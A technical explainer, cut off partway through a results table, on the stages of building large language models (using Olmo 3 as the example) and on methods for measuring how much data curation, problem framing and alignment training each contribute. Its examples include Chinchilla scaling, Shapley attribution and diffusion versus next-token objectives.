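# How much data quality, problem framing and alignment each contribute to large language models

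## The stages of building a language model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers build a model in stages. They decide what it should learn to do and how they will judge it, collect and clean a very large amount of text, and train a neural network to predict that text. Then they train the network further until it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. The stages differ in cost by orders of magnitude, and researchers still argue over how much each contributes to the model's ability and behavior.

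Most developers disclose only part of how they build their models. *What Carries Forward* (2026), a review of how much developers disclose about pretraining, checked 41 model releases. Of these, 37 met its criterion for reporting the size of the training data, and two met its criterion for reporting the computation used in the final run. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, has far fuller documentation than most. The institute published the training text, the code, the logs and saved copies of the model from every stage, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the work step by step, including its costs. The larger of the two Olmo 3 models, with 32 billion parameters, is a good example of how a language model is built.

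### Tokens, parameters, loss and compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position in the text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, in small steps to improve these predictions. The loss at each position is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. The loss is 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and zero for certainty. Pretraining loss is the average of these losses over held-out text, which the developer kept out of training, and lower is better.

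Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Passing a token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. A run with N parameters and D tokens therefore needs roughly

C = 6ND

operations. A small model of 1 billion parameters that reads 20 billion tokens costs 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The larger Olmo 3 model read 5.5 trillion tokens in pretraining, which comes to about 1.06 × 10²⁴, close to 9,000 times as much.

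With a fixed compute budget, a developer must choose between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who had found that loss falls along a smooth power law as models grow, advised putting most new compute into size. For ten times the budget, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded instead that size and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters and which developers lower as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their runs and measured some losses midway, before the rate had come down, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be.

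Hoffmann and colleagues condensed their runs into a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size and data. The field calls it the Chinchilla law, after the model they built to test it:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the penalty for a model of finite size, and B/D^b is the penalty for a finite amount of training data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, a ≈ 0.34 and b ≈ 0.28. For Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the size penalty is 0.05 and the data penalty is 0.25. Chinchilla used about the same compute, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Its penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, so the total drops from 0.30 to 0.25.

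To find the best split of a budget, replace D with C/(6N) and find the N that minimizes the loss. N should then grow as C^(b/(a+b)) and D as C^(a/(a+b)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the derivation and explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget because a and b are nearly equal. This gives a rule of thumb, and the usual figure is 20 tokens per parameter, but it is only approximate. With the exponents above, a thousandfold increase in compute would about double the ratio, and the formula on its own put the best size for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, well below the 70 billion that Hoffmann and colleagues chose.

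The rule also covers only how to get the lowest loss for a given training budget. A developer who expects heavy use wants a smaller model, which is cheaper to run, and will train it on far more tokens per parameter than the rule recommends. Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter.

The formula has no term for the characteristics of the text. The values of E, A and B depend on the corpus, so losses on different texts are not directly comparable. Researchers often measure an improvement in data as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

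### From plan to base model

Problem framing comes first. Developers choose what the model will predict or earn rewards for, in what format, and how they will test it. The Olmo team wanted a model that could reason over long documents, call software tools, write code, follow instructions, chat and recall facts. For the early stages, the team kept the standard objective, next-token prediction. Training a 32-billion-parameter model for every idea would have been too expensive, so the team tried ideas on models of at most 1 billion parameters. Models that small often score no better than chance on mathematics and coding, so choosing the test took more thought than choosing the objective.

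Ettinger and colleagues built a suite of 43 tasks, with an easy version for small models. The easy version measures the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, in bits per byte of answer text, whether or not the model would have produced that answer. They also set aside four benchmarks and did not run them on Olmo 3 until release. Problem framing uses little compute compared with a full training run, and later choices about data depend on the evaluations it produces.

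Data curation turns raw text into a training mix by extracting, filtering, deduplicating and weighting it. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 9.7 billion. Adding academic papers, code and other sources brought the pool to 9.3 trillion tokens. From this pool the team drew a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens: 76% web pages, 14% academic PDFs, 7% code, and small amounts of mathematical and encyclopedic text. The first round of web filtering cost about $11,300 in rented machines, while Ettinger and colleagues price the 56 days from the start of training to the evaluated model at $2.75 million.

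Pretraining starts from random parameters and lowers the next-token loss on that mix. The run took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs (the processors that do the arithmetic) and another 35 days on 1,024. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly and has learned grammar, facts and code, but it does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as a page of exam problems would.

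Mid-training keeps the same objective but changes the data. The Olmo team used 100 billion tokens: roughly a fifth synthetic mathematics, a fifth code, 14% question-and-answer text, 8% worked reasoning, 6% instructions with responses, and the rest selected web pages and PDFs. The team ran this stage twice with the data in different orders and averaged the parameters of the two resulting models. Training on a further 100 billion tokens, about a third of them from long documents, extended the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once) from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

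The model at this point is called the base model, although it has already been trained on instructions and worked reasoning as well as raw text. The team had held such material back from pretraining partly because it affects test scores so strongly that it would have made other sources harder to compare.

### From base model to product

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with good answers, reducing next-token loss on the answers alone. SFT for Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, used 2.25 million examples, about 45 billion tokens, with two passes through the data. Other developers' reasoning models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the answers, so some of what SFT adds to Olmo 3 comes from the training of those models. After SFT, the model answers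 in the intended format and reasons at length.

Preference optimization works from pairs, a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. The Olmo team used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to maximize the average of

log σ( (β/|y₁|) · log[π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)] − (β/|y₂|) · log[π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)] )

Here y₁ is the better answer, y₂ is the worse one, and |y| is an answer's length in tokens. π(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀(y) is the probability from a frozen copy made before the stage began. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how closely the new model must stay to the old one. The expression grows when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse. For 200,000 prompts, the team took the better answer from a 32-billion-parameter model and the worse from a related 0.6-billion-parameter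 model. The trained model leans toward the stronger model's kind of answer.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on its own attempts. Olmo 3 made eight attempts at each problem. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solution, ran code against test cases and checked whether responses obeyed explicit constraints. For open-ended chat, another language model graded the responses. Training then made the tokens in an attempt more probable if it scored above the average of its group of eight, and less probable if it scored below. Groups in which all eight attempts scored the same were dropped because they provided no training signal.

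The first RL run used about 105,000 prompts and lasted 750 steps. Each step included 1,024 attempts, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Generating the attempts took about five times as much GPU capacity as training on them. According to Ai2's announcement, *Olmo 3* (2025), the team resumed the run after the launch for 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

The GPU-days in this table (one GPU running for one day) follow from the durations and GPU counts that Ettinger and colleagues report.

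| Stage, 32-billion-parameter model | Material | What training improves | GPU-days, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | next-token loss | 40,700 |
| Mid-training | two runs of 100 billion tokens | next-token loss | 1,500 |
| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens | next-token loss | 1,000 |
| SFT | 45 billion tokens | next-token loss on answers | 1,500 for four trial runs |
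| DPO | 200,000 pairs | preference for the better answer | up to 50 per run |
| RL, first release | 105,000 prompts, 750 steps | reward | 1,100 |
| RL, extension | same prompts, about 1,550 more steps | reward | 4,700 |

By these counts, training the base model took about 94% of the GPU time for the first release, or about 85% if the RL extension is included. The figures leave out experiments on smaller models and much of the testing between stages.

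The order of the stages varies between developers. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same order as Olmo 3, but in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence reports a flagship model that went through RL first. The team trained five specialist copies, merged their parameters into one model, and finished with SFT on 330 billion tokens, about seven times what Olmo 3 used. The model's pretraining data also included about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, some of them SFT-style examples, so "pretraining" covers different things in different laboratories. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) proposes one formulation for both fixed text and generated attempts, with no separate algorithm for each stage.

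### Counting attempts with pass@k

RL works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and a test that allows one attempt per problem may not show whether it does. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. In a group of eight, the size used for Olmo 3, the chance is about 15%, so roughly one group in seven contains a correct attempt for RL to reinforce.

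A higher score on single attempts after RL can mean that the model has learned something new, or that it has become more reliable at something it rarely did before. Comparing pass@k at large k before and after training helps distinguish these cases. The comparison is unreliable when the model can guess the answer. On a question with four options, random guessing has a 99% chance of finding the right one within 16 attempts.

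### Two meanings of alignment

Some writers use "alignment" for post-training in general, including training that makes a model better at mathematics or code. Others use it only for training meant to shape a model's conduct and values, such as honesty, refusals and attention to what the user intends. From here on, "alignment training" has the second meaning, and the rest of post-training is called "post-training for skill".

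You can't tell from the algorithm alone whether a stage is aligning a model with human values or training its skills. Ettinger and colleagues note that earlier work used preference tuning mainly to bring models into line with human values, and they used the same method to improve reasoning. Safety prompts (harmful requests, attempts to trick a model out of its rules, and questions it should decline) make up about 4% of their SFT examples and 6% of their DPO pairs. The RL prompts cover mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat, with no separate safety set. The two purposes overlap, since a model that grades open-ended chat may well reward good manners along with good content. Still, a study that removes "the alignment stage" from a pipeline like this one mostly removes training for skill.

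### What the pipeline leaves open

The GPU-days spent on a stage don't measure how much it contributes to what the finished model can do or how it behaves, because a stage that uses little compute may change the model's answers more than one that uses far more.

Early stages of training may limit what later ones can achieve, so that no amount of post-training makes up for a poor corpus or a badly chosen objective. Such a limit is plausible for skills because, in reinforcement learning, a model has no correct attempts to learn from on a problem it never solves. Experiments are needed to determine whether this limit restricts models in practice and whether a similar one applies to conduct.

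The order of training stages may affect the resulting model. Olmo 3 Think's training ended with reinforcement learning, while the K2-Horizon flagship's ended with supervised fine-tuning. If only the total content of training mattered, the same material would produce the same model in either order.

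## How the contribution of one stage is measured

Researchers measure a stage's contribution by comparing models that went through it with models that skipped it or got a worse version. They can change one ingredient and retrain, train every combination of several ingredients, convert an improvement into the compute that would have produced the same gain, or fit a statistical model to systems that other developers have released. These methods can produce very different estimates for the same stage, and only some of the difference comes from measurement error.

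### Changing one ingredient

In an ablation, a researcher trains a model, changes one ingredient, trains again with everything else held fixed, and gives both models the same test. *ReScraper* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning web pages, includes a careful example. The team trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on its own corpus and five times on a rival corpus, UltraX, changing the random seed each time. The seed sets chance elements of training, such as the model's starting parameters. The average benchmark score was 0.154 for the ReScraper corpus and 0.142 for UltraX, and the worst ReScraper run beat the best UltraX run.

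An ablation measures the effect of one ingredient in the presence of all the others, and that effect may change when the others change. For example, an ablation that compares two corpora can show which is better for one model, at one size, with one set of training settings. It doesn't show how much the choice of corpus would matter with ten times the compute, or after post-training.

Replacing components one at a time can make each one look more important than it was. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern Transformer (the network design behind most current language models) and put older versions of four components back in, one at a time. Multiplying the four separate effects together suggested that the modern components cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.55. When the team reverted all four at once, the factor was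 only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T because it doesn't fit the other parts.

### Training every combination

A crossed grid pairs every version of one ingredient with every version of another, which shows how they interact. Two versions of each ingredient give four models. The scores in this table are invented.

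| Invented example | Ordinary post-training | Better post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 20 | 22 |
| Better data | 40 | 70 |

The two improvements together add 50 points. If the developer improves post-training first, that adds 2 points (from 20 to 22), and better data then adds 48 (from 22 to 70). If the developer improves the data first, that adds 20 points (from 20 to 40), and better post-training then adds 30 (from 40 to 70). "First" refers to the order in which the developer makes the improvements, but post-training runs after pretraining in all four models.

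The two improvements reinforce each other, and the size of this interaction is 70 − 40 − 22 + 20 = 28 points. Ablations that add each improvement separately to the weakest model leave out the interaction, so they account for only 20 + 2 = 22 of the 50 points. Ablations that remove each improvement separately from the best model count the interaction twice, so their total is 48 + 30 = 78 points.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages over the orders. Data gets (20 + 48)/2 = 34 points and post-training gets (2 + 30)/2 = 16. In other words, each gets the effect it has alone plus half of the interaction. For n ingredients, the value of ingredient i is

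φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other ingredients, |S| is the number of ingredients in S, and v is the score of a model with those improvements. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. As *Compositional RL* (2026) explains, this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable ingredients get equal credit, an ingredient that never changes the result gets nothing, and when two tests are combined, each ingredient's share is the sum of its shares for the separate tests.

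Splitting the interaction equally is still a convention. The Shapley value assigns data 68% of the gain, but with the same four scores, data's share is 40% if it is added first and 96% if it is added last. For post-training, the range is 4% to 60%. When stages interact, a stage's percentage share has no single value. For a developer deciding what to work on next, the relevant row of the table is more useful than the average, because better post-training adds 30 points with the better data and 2 points without it.

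The shares also depend on how widely the researcher varied each ingredient. Suppose the comparison had started from a corpus halfway between the two, with invented scores of 30 under ordinary post-training and 46 under better post-training. The best model and the two post-training recipes are unchanged, but the Shapley values are now 17 for data and 23 for post-training. Data now has the smaller share only because the researcher varied it less.

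Some real grids show almost no interaction. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) crosses two network designs with two web corpora. The newer design's loss falls faster as compute grows, and its advantage in the fitted exponent is nearly the same on both corpora, 0.0055 on one and 0.0051 on the other. With results like these, it makes sense to describe the effect of the design without naming the corpus.

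In other grids, some components lower the score on average. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports results for all 32 combinations of five components that developers add to a language model to make it an agent: tool use, reasoning, reflection, memory and planning. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177, while memory and planning had negative values. Tool use therefore accounts for 108% of the net gain. The paper instead counts negative values as positive, which gives tool use 70% of the total. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, memory had a positive value. The agent with all five components solved 24% of 100 GSM8K problems, while the best combination of three solved 43%.

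The contribution of training data can also change during a training run. For *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026), researchers divided arithmetic problems into eight groups and trained a model on each of the 256 possible combinations of groups, with three seeds. On test problems with five operators, the contribution of training problems with three or four operators rose early on, then leveled off or declined. Five-operator problems became the largest contributor only later, so a measurement taken early in training would have missed this.

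Each extra ingredient doubles the number of models, so full grids are rare in pretraining. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) calculates that exact Shapley values for K languages would require 2^K − 1 pretrained models, or 1,023 for ten languages. It instead estimates the values from how each language's text changes the model during a single run. Larger grids usually have few repeat runs. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), for example, crosses seven model recipes with seven corpora and has one run for each combination.

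### Converting gains into compute

Five points on a mathematics test and five points on a reading test are not the same amount of progress. The compute-equivalent gain puts improvements on a common scale. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its score.
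2. Train a model with the same compute and with the improvement, and measure its higher score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

All the models should be the best size for their compute. Otherwise, the measured effect of an improvement includes how much it compensates for a poorly chosen size.

The third step often requires models that nobody has trained, in which case researchers can only estimate a lower bound. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that learned to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues estimated Toolformer's gain on those tests at more than 20. They took all their scores from other people's papers and don't have high confidence in any single estimate.

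Their figures for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, vary widely by test. InstructGPT's post-training used about 0.3% as much compute as its original training. The gain was more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language tests, but there was no gain on many tests.

A small error in the loss, or in the assumed minimum that training can reach, makes a large difference to the estimated compute gain. In Gundlach and colleagues' small Transformers, the loss above this minimum fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.093. At that rate, cutting it by 5% takes 0.95^(−1/0.093), or about 1.7 times the compute, and cutting it by 20% takes 11 times.

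Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes the gain from a better method as a leftward shift in the curve of capability against training compute. If the old and new curves are parallel, one number describes the shift at every scale. If the new curve is steeper, the gain grows with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of loss and 29 times as efficient at a lower one. They treat the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C.

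Extrapolating such a function far beyond the measured range is risky. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million parameters to the compute budgets of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since the LSTM. When they raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%, while keeping the curve fixed to a measured point, the total ranged from 485-fold to about 35,900-fold.

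The result also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The efficiency gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers.

For some outcomes, the gain has no finite value. If the old method levels off below the new score, no amount of compute will close the gap. This could easily happen with a model's conduct. If more pretraining alone never makes a base model reliably decline harmful requests, a ratio of compute budgets cannot measure what alignment training adds.

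### Regression over published models

Researchers outside a large developer can't retrain its models, but they can run a regression on published results. They collect each model's size, training data, release date and test scores, choose a formula that links these quantities, and fit it to the data to estimate how much of the improvement is associated with each factor. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI did this for 231 language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They attributed 60–95% of the gains to more compute and data, and 5–40% to new algorithms. Their "algorithms" include improvements in data quality, as noted in a project proposal on the funding site Manifund, so the split doesn't show how much data curation contributed.

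The main weakness is that developers do not choose their budgets at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows the problem with a simplified form of the formula that Ho and colleagues used:

ln L = k − b ln D − g t − b q

L is the loss, k is a constant, D is the amount of data, t is the year, and q is how far a developer's methods are ahead of that year's average. The regression has no measurement of q, so its estimate of annual progress, g/b, is right only if q and D are unrelated. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress. If better methods let developers use less data, it overestimates progress. In Whitfill's simulations, the true rate was 45% a year, but the regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between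 q and D was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5.

Whitfill also points out that b is near 0.37 in controlled experiments but near 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. As a first guess, the regression may therefore overstate annual progress about ninefold, or sevenfold if b is 0.28, the original Chinchilla value. Ho and colleagues had attributed their low value to the scale of the models in their data. Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, called Whitfill's argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and noted that published estimates of progress in pretraining range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

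Regressions can leave a lot unexplained. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 on one benchmark into scale, progress shared by the whole industry, each company's own methods, and effects specific to the individual model. The total gain was 2.5 on a log-odds scale, to which shared progress contributed 0.7 and model-specific effects −1.3. Regressions are useful for suggesting which experiments to run. Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, call their regression over 92 open models observational, and they trained small models to check two of its findings.

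### Tests, tuning and chance

Loss is the most precise measure, but losses on different corpora are not comparable, and any shared held-out text favors the corpus that resembles it most. Researchers therefore use benchmark tasks, which are noisier. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data on the relationship between loss and task scores and found that a simple linear law fit closely in only 39% of cases.

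Identical training settings can also favor one dataset over another. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM, a public web corpus, and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. The original corpus produced the better model at one common learning rate, but a slightly higher rate reversed the result. Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should judge each corpus at its own best settings, as a developer would use it. Finding those settings takes many runs, so they suggest training the small models at a very low learning rate instead. Across 23 data recipes, the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from 1-billion-parameter models with tuned training settings.

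Uneven tuning has inflated claims about the speed of new optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW, the usual choice. Earlier papers had claimed that alternatives were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Adjusting only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, the best alternatives were at most 1.4 times as fast on small models and 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion parameters.

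A measured difference can also be due to chance. The usual error bar on a benchmark score covers only the choice of questions, not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run, changing only the random seed. The usual error bar on its 1,000-question test was ±3.4 percentage points, and the variation between runs was about twice that. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a milder case. Across three seeds, the effect of a short warm-up on synthetic data ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points on a grammar test, while its effect on each of the other task categories kept the same sign. When repeated runs cost too much, *Signal and Noise* (2025) recommends measuring how much the score varies between the last few checkpoints of a single run.

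Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences because they combine four scores instead of two. If each score has a standard deviation of 3 points from run to run, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, and the interaction has one of 6. With one run per cell, the invented interaction of 28 points would stand out clearly, but one of 5 points could not be distinguished from run-to-run variation.

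### Several experiments in one run

Controlled pretraining experiments take a lot of compute, but several can be run within a single training run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the OLMo 2 family on 210 billion tokens and ran ten experiments at the same time. In one they inserted facts about fictional entities, in another they added the answers to benchmark questions, and in a third they replaced 0.09% of the data with synthetic mathematics problems. Together the ten experiments changed 1.8% of the training tokens. Five of them repeated earlier studies, and all five reproduced the original findings.

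The original OLMo 2 model was the control, since it had trained on the same data apart from the changes. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, it scored 55.5% and the modified model scored 55.2%.

Experiments can share a training run only if they don't affect each other's outcomes. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if the outcome of each one has the same probability distribution whichever of the others are present. Checking this directly for ten experiments would take 1,024 training runs, so they instead took a saved copy of the model from partway through pretraining and trained it for a few more steps, with material from one experiment making up about 1% of the data. They then measured the outcomes of all the experiments to see whether that material had changed the outcome of any other experiment. They repeated this for each experiment, and once more with all the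 material together.

To check that the method could detect interference, they tried it on benchmarks likely to overlap. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised the score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no significant interference among their own ten experiments, although the test did not suit the one on verbatim memorization. Because the test uses only a few steps of training, it could also miss effects that build up slowly.

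Bordt and Pawelczyk expect the approach to work best for small data changes with easily measured effects. Experiments that replace much of the corpus, or that target similar behavior, may well interfere with each other. Comparing two whole corpora or two training objectives still takes separate runs.

### Checking a claim that one stage matters more

- Which versions of each stage did the researchers compare, and did they vary one much more widely than the other?
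- Did they train the combinations? If they changed one thing at a time, did they start from the weak model or the finished one?
- Which test did they use, and does one of the stages train directly for it?
- How large were the models, and does the claim extrapolate beyond them?
- Did each version get its own tuning?
- How many seeds did they run, and is the difference larger than the spread between seeds?
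- If the evidence comes from published models, what else changed along with the stage in question?

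## Problem framing in the training objective, the task format and the test

Training moves a model toward the target its developers chose, which may differ from the goal they had in mind. Call the goal Y, the target in the training data Y′ and the input X. If a model f minimizes squared error, its best possible prediction is the average of Y′ over all cases with the same input, written E[Y′|X]. The distance between the model's prediction and the best prediction of the goal then has two parts:

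f(X) − E[Y|X] = ( f(X) − E[Y′|X] ) + ( E[Y′|X] − E[Y|X] )

More data and compute reduce the error in predicting the target, as long as the model is large enough to represent the pattern. They don't reduce the gap between the target and the goal, which depends only on the choice of target. The same applies to language models, except that their best prediction is a probability distribution over tokens. A gap that varies from case to case can lead to wrong decisions however well the model predicts its target, while a constant gap may do little harm because it leaves the ranking of cases unchanged.

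### Predicting cost in place of illness

Hospitals and insurers in the United States use software to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used tool, using records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The tool predicted each patient's medical costs, and the hospital used this prediction as a measure of need.

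The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 over the year and White patients cost $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had worse access to care. Black patients at the score that triggered automatic enrollment therefore had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

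To isolate the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
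| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, whereas more data would only have made the first predictor better at predicting cost. The team then worked with the tool's manufacturer, which had records on 3.7 million patients. In those records, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index that combined cost and health, without changing the rest of the system, reduced the excess to 7,758.

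### From costs to text

A base model learns to predict the next token of existing text. If a question usually appears online with a popular but wrong answer, a perfect next-token predictor gives that answer a high probability. Training on more text of the same kind makes the model's estimate of that probability more precise but does not make the answer correct.

The comparison with the health-care tool is limited because a language model learns about many kinds of text at once. It can answer differently when a prompt reads like a medical textbook than when it reads like a forum post. A better prompt or later training may still draw out knowledge that a base model doesn't show by default.

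The choice between pretraining objectives is also less a matter of right and wrong targets than it may seem, because next-token prediction and its main rival, masked diffusion, have the same perfect solution. That solution is the true probability distribution of the text, which a model can build up from left to right or in any other order. In principle, a model trained on either objective would reach it with unlimited data and compute, so experiments that compare the two mostly measure how much compute or text each one needs to get close.

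### Next-token prediction against diffusion

To train a masked diffusion model, developers draw a random masking rate for each text, hide roughly that share of its tokens and train the model to predict them from the rest. To generate text, the model starts with masked positions and fills them in, usually beginning with its most confident predictions. It can fill several positions at once, so generation can be faster than with next-token prediction.

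Wang, He and colleagues trained about 1,700 models to measure how much extra training compute this speed requires (*Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, 2026). Autoregressive models are the ordinary kind that predict the next token. The researchers tried diffusion over the whole text and over short blocks, where the model goes from block to block in order but fills each block in any order. They also tried splitting the network into one part that reads the finished text and another that fills the gaps. For each design, they took the lowest loss at 10²⁰ operations and calculated how much less compute next-token prediction needed to match it.

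| Tokens per block | Compute multiple, single network | Compute multiple, split network |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (whole sequence) | 12.8 | not tested |
| 32 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| 16 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

A block of one token would amount to next-token prediction, so the gap shrinks as the two objectives become more alike. The designs ranked almost the same by average accuracy on eight benchmarks as by loss, and the gap in loss held at three times the budget. The study used one random seed and one learning-rate setting for every design, so tuning each design separately could change the exact multiples.

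Some of the gap in earlier work came from how researchers scored diffusion models. The older method averages over random orders of filling in the tokens, which the models don't use when they generate text. Wang, He and colleagues scored their full-sequence models both ways and got a multiple of 17.8 with the older method and 12.8 with the models' normal order.

*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) is more favorable to diffusion and suggests that it could overtake next-token prediction at very large scale. In the curves fitted by Wang, He and colleagues, full-sequence diffusion also improves slightly faster, with an exponent of −0.0659 against −0.0618 for next-token prediction. Extended in a straight line, however, those curves meet at around 10³⁷ operations, trillions of times the compute of Olmo 3's pretraining run. An extrapolation that long is unreliable, but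 the difference in slope closes little of the gap at any realistic budget.

Diffusion looks better than next-token prediction when text is scarce and the model has to read it many times. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reported that masked diffusion consistently won in this setting. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the advantage, then removed most of it by using much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small and discourages memorization. With 257 million parameters, 100 million unique tokens and the usual weight decay, the loss was 3.60 for diffusion and 3.88 for next-token prediction. With the stronger weight decay, it was 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for next-token prediction. The two methods were then about level, because the diffusion figures are upper bounds. *What Makes Diffusion Language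 Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) similarly credited the random removal of input tokens more than the diffusion objective.

Xu and colleagues also added masking to ordinary training by having the model predict the next token on both a clean and a partly masked copy of each text. Loss fell at every model size they tested, from 3.347 to 3.317 for the largest. They estimated that the improvement was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text, which allows a change of framing to be compared with a change in the amount of data, though not in its quality.

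### Predicting several tokens ahead

Many recent models, including DeepSeek's and Kimi K3, also learn to predict tokens further ahead. At generation time, the extra predictions speed up output by serving as a draft for the main model to check. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) tested whether the extra objective also makes a better model. Every model trained on the same 31.5 billion tokens, and the multi-token models predicted three additional tokens at each position.

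| 1.2-billion-parameter models | Next-token | Standard multi-token | Soft multi-token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 10.57 | 10.89 | 10.74 |
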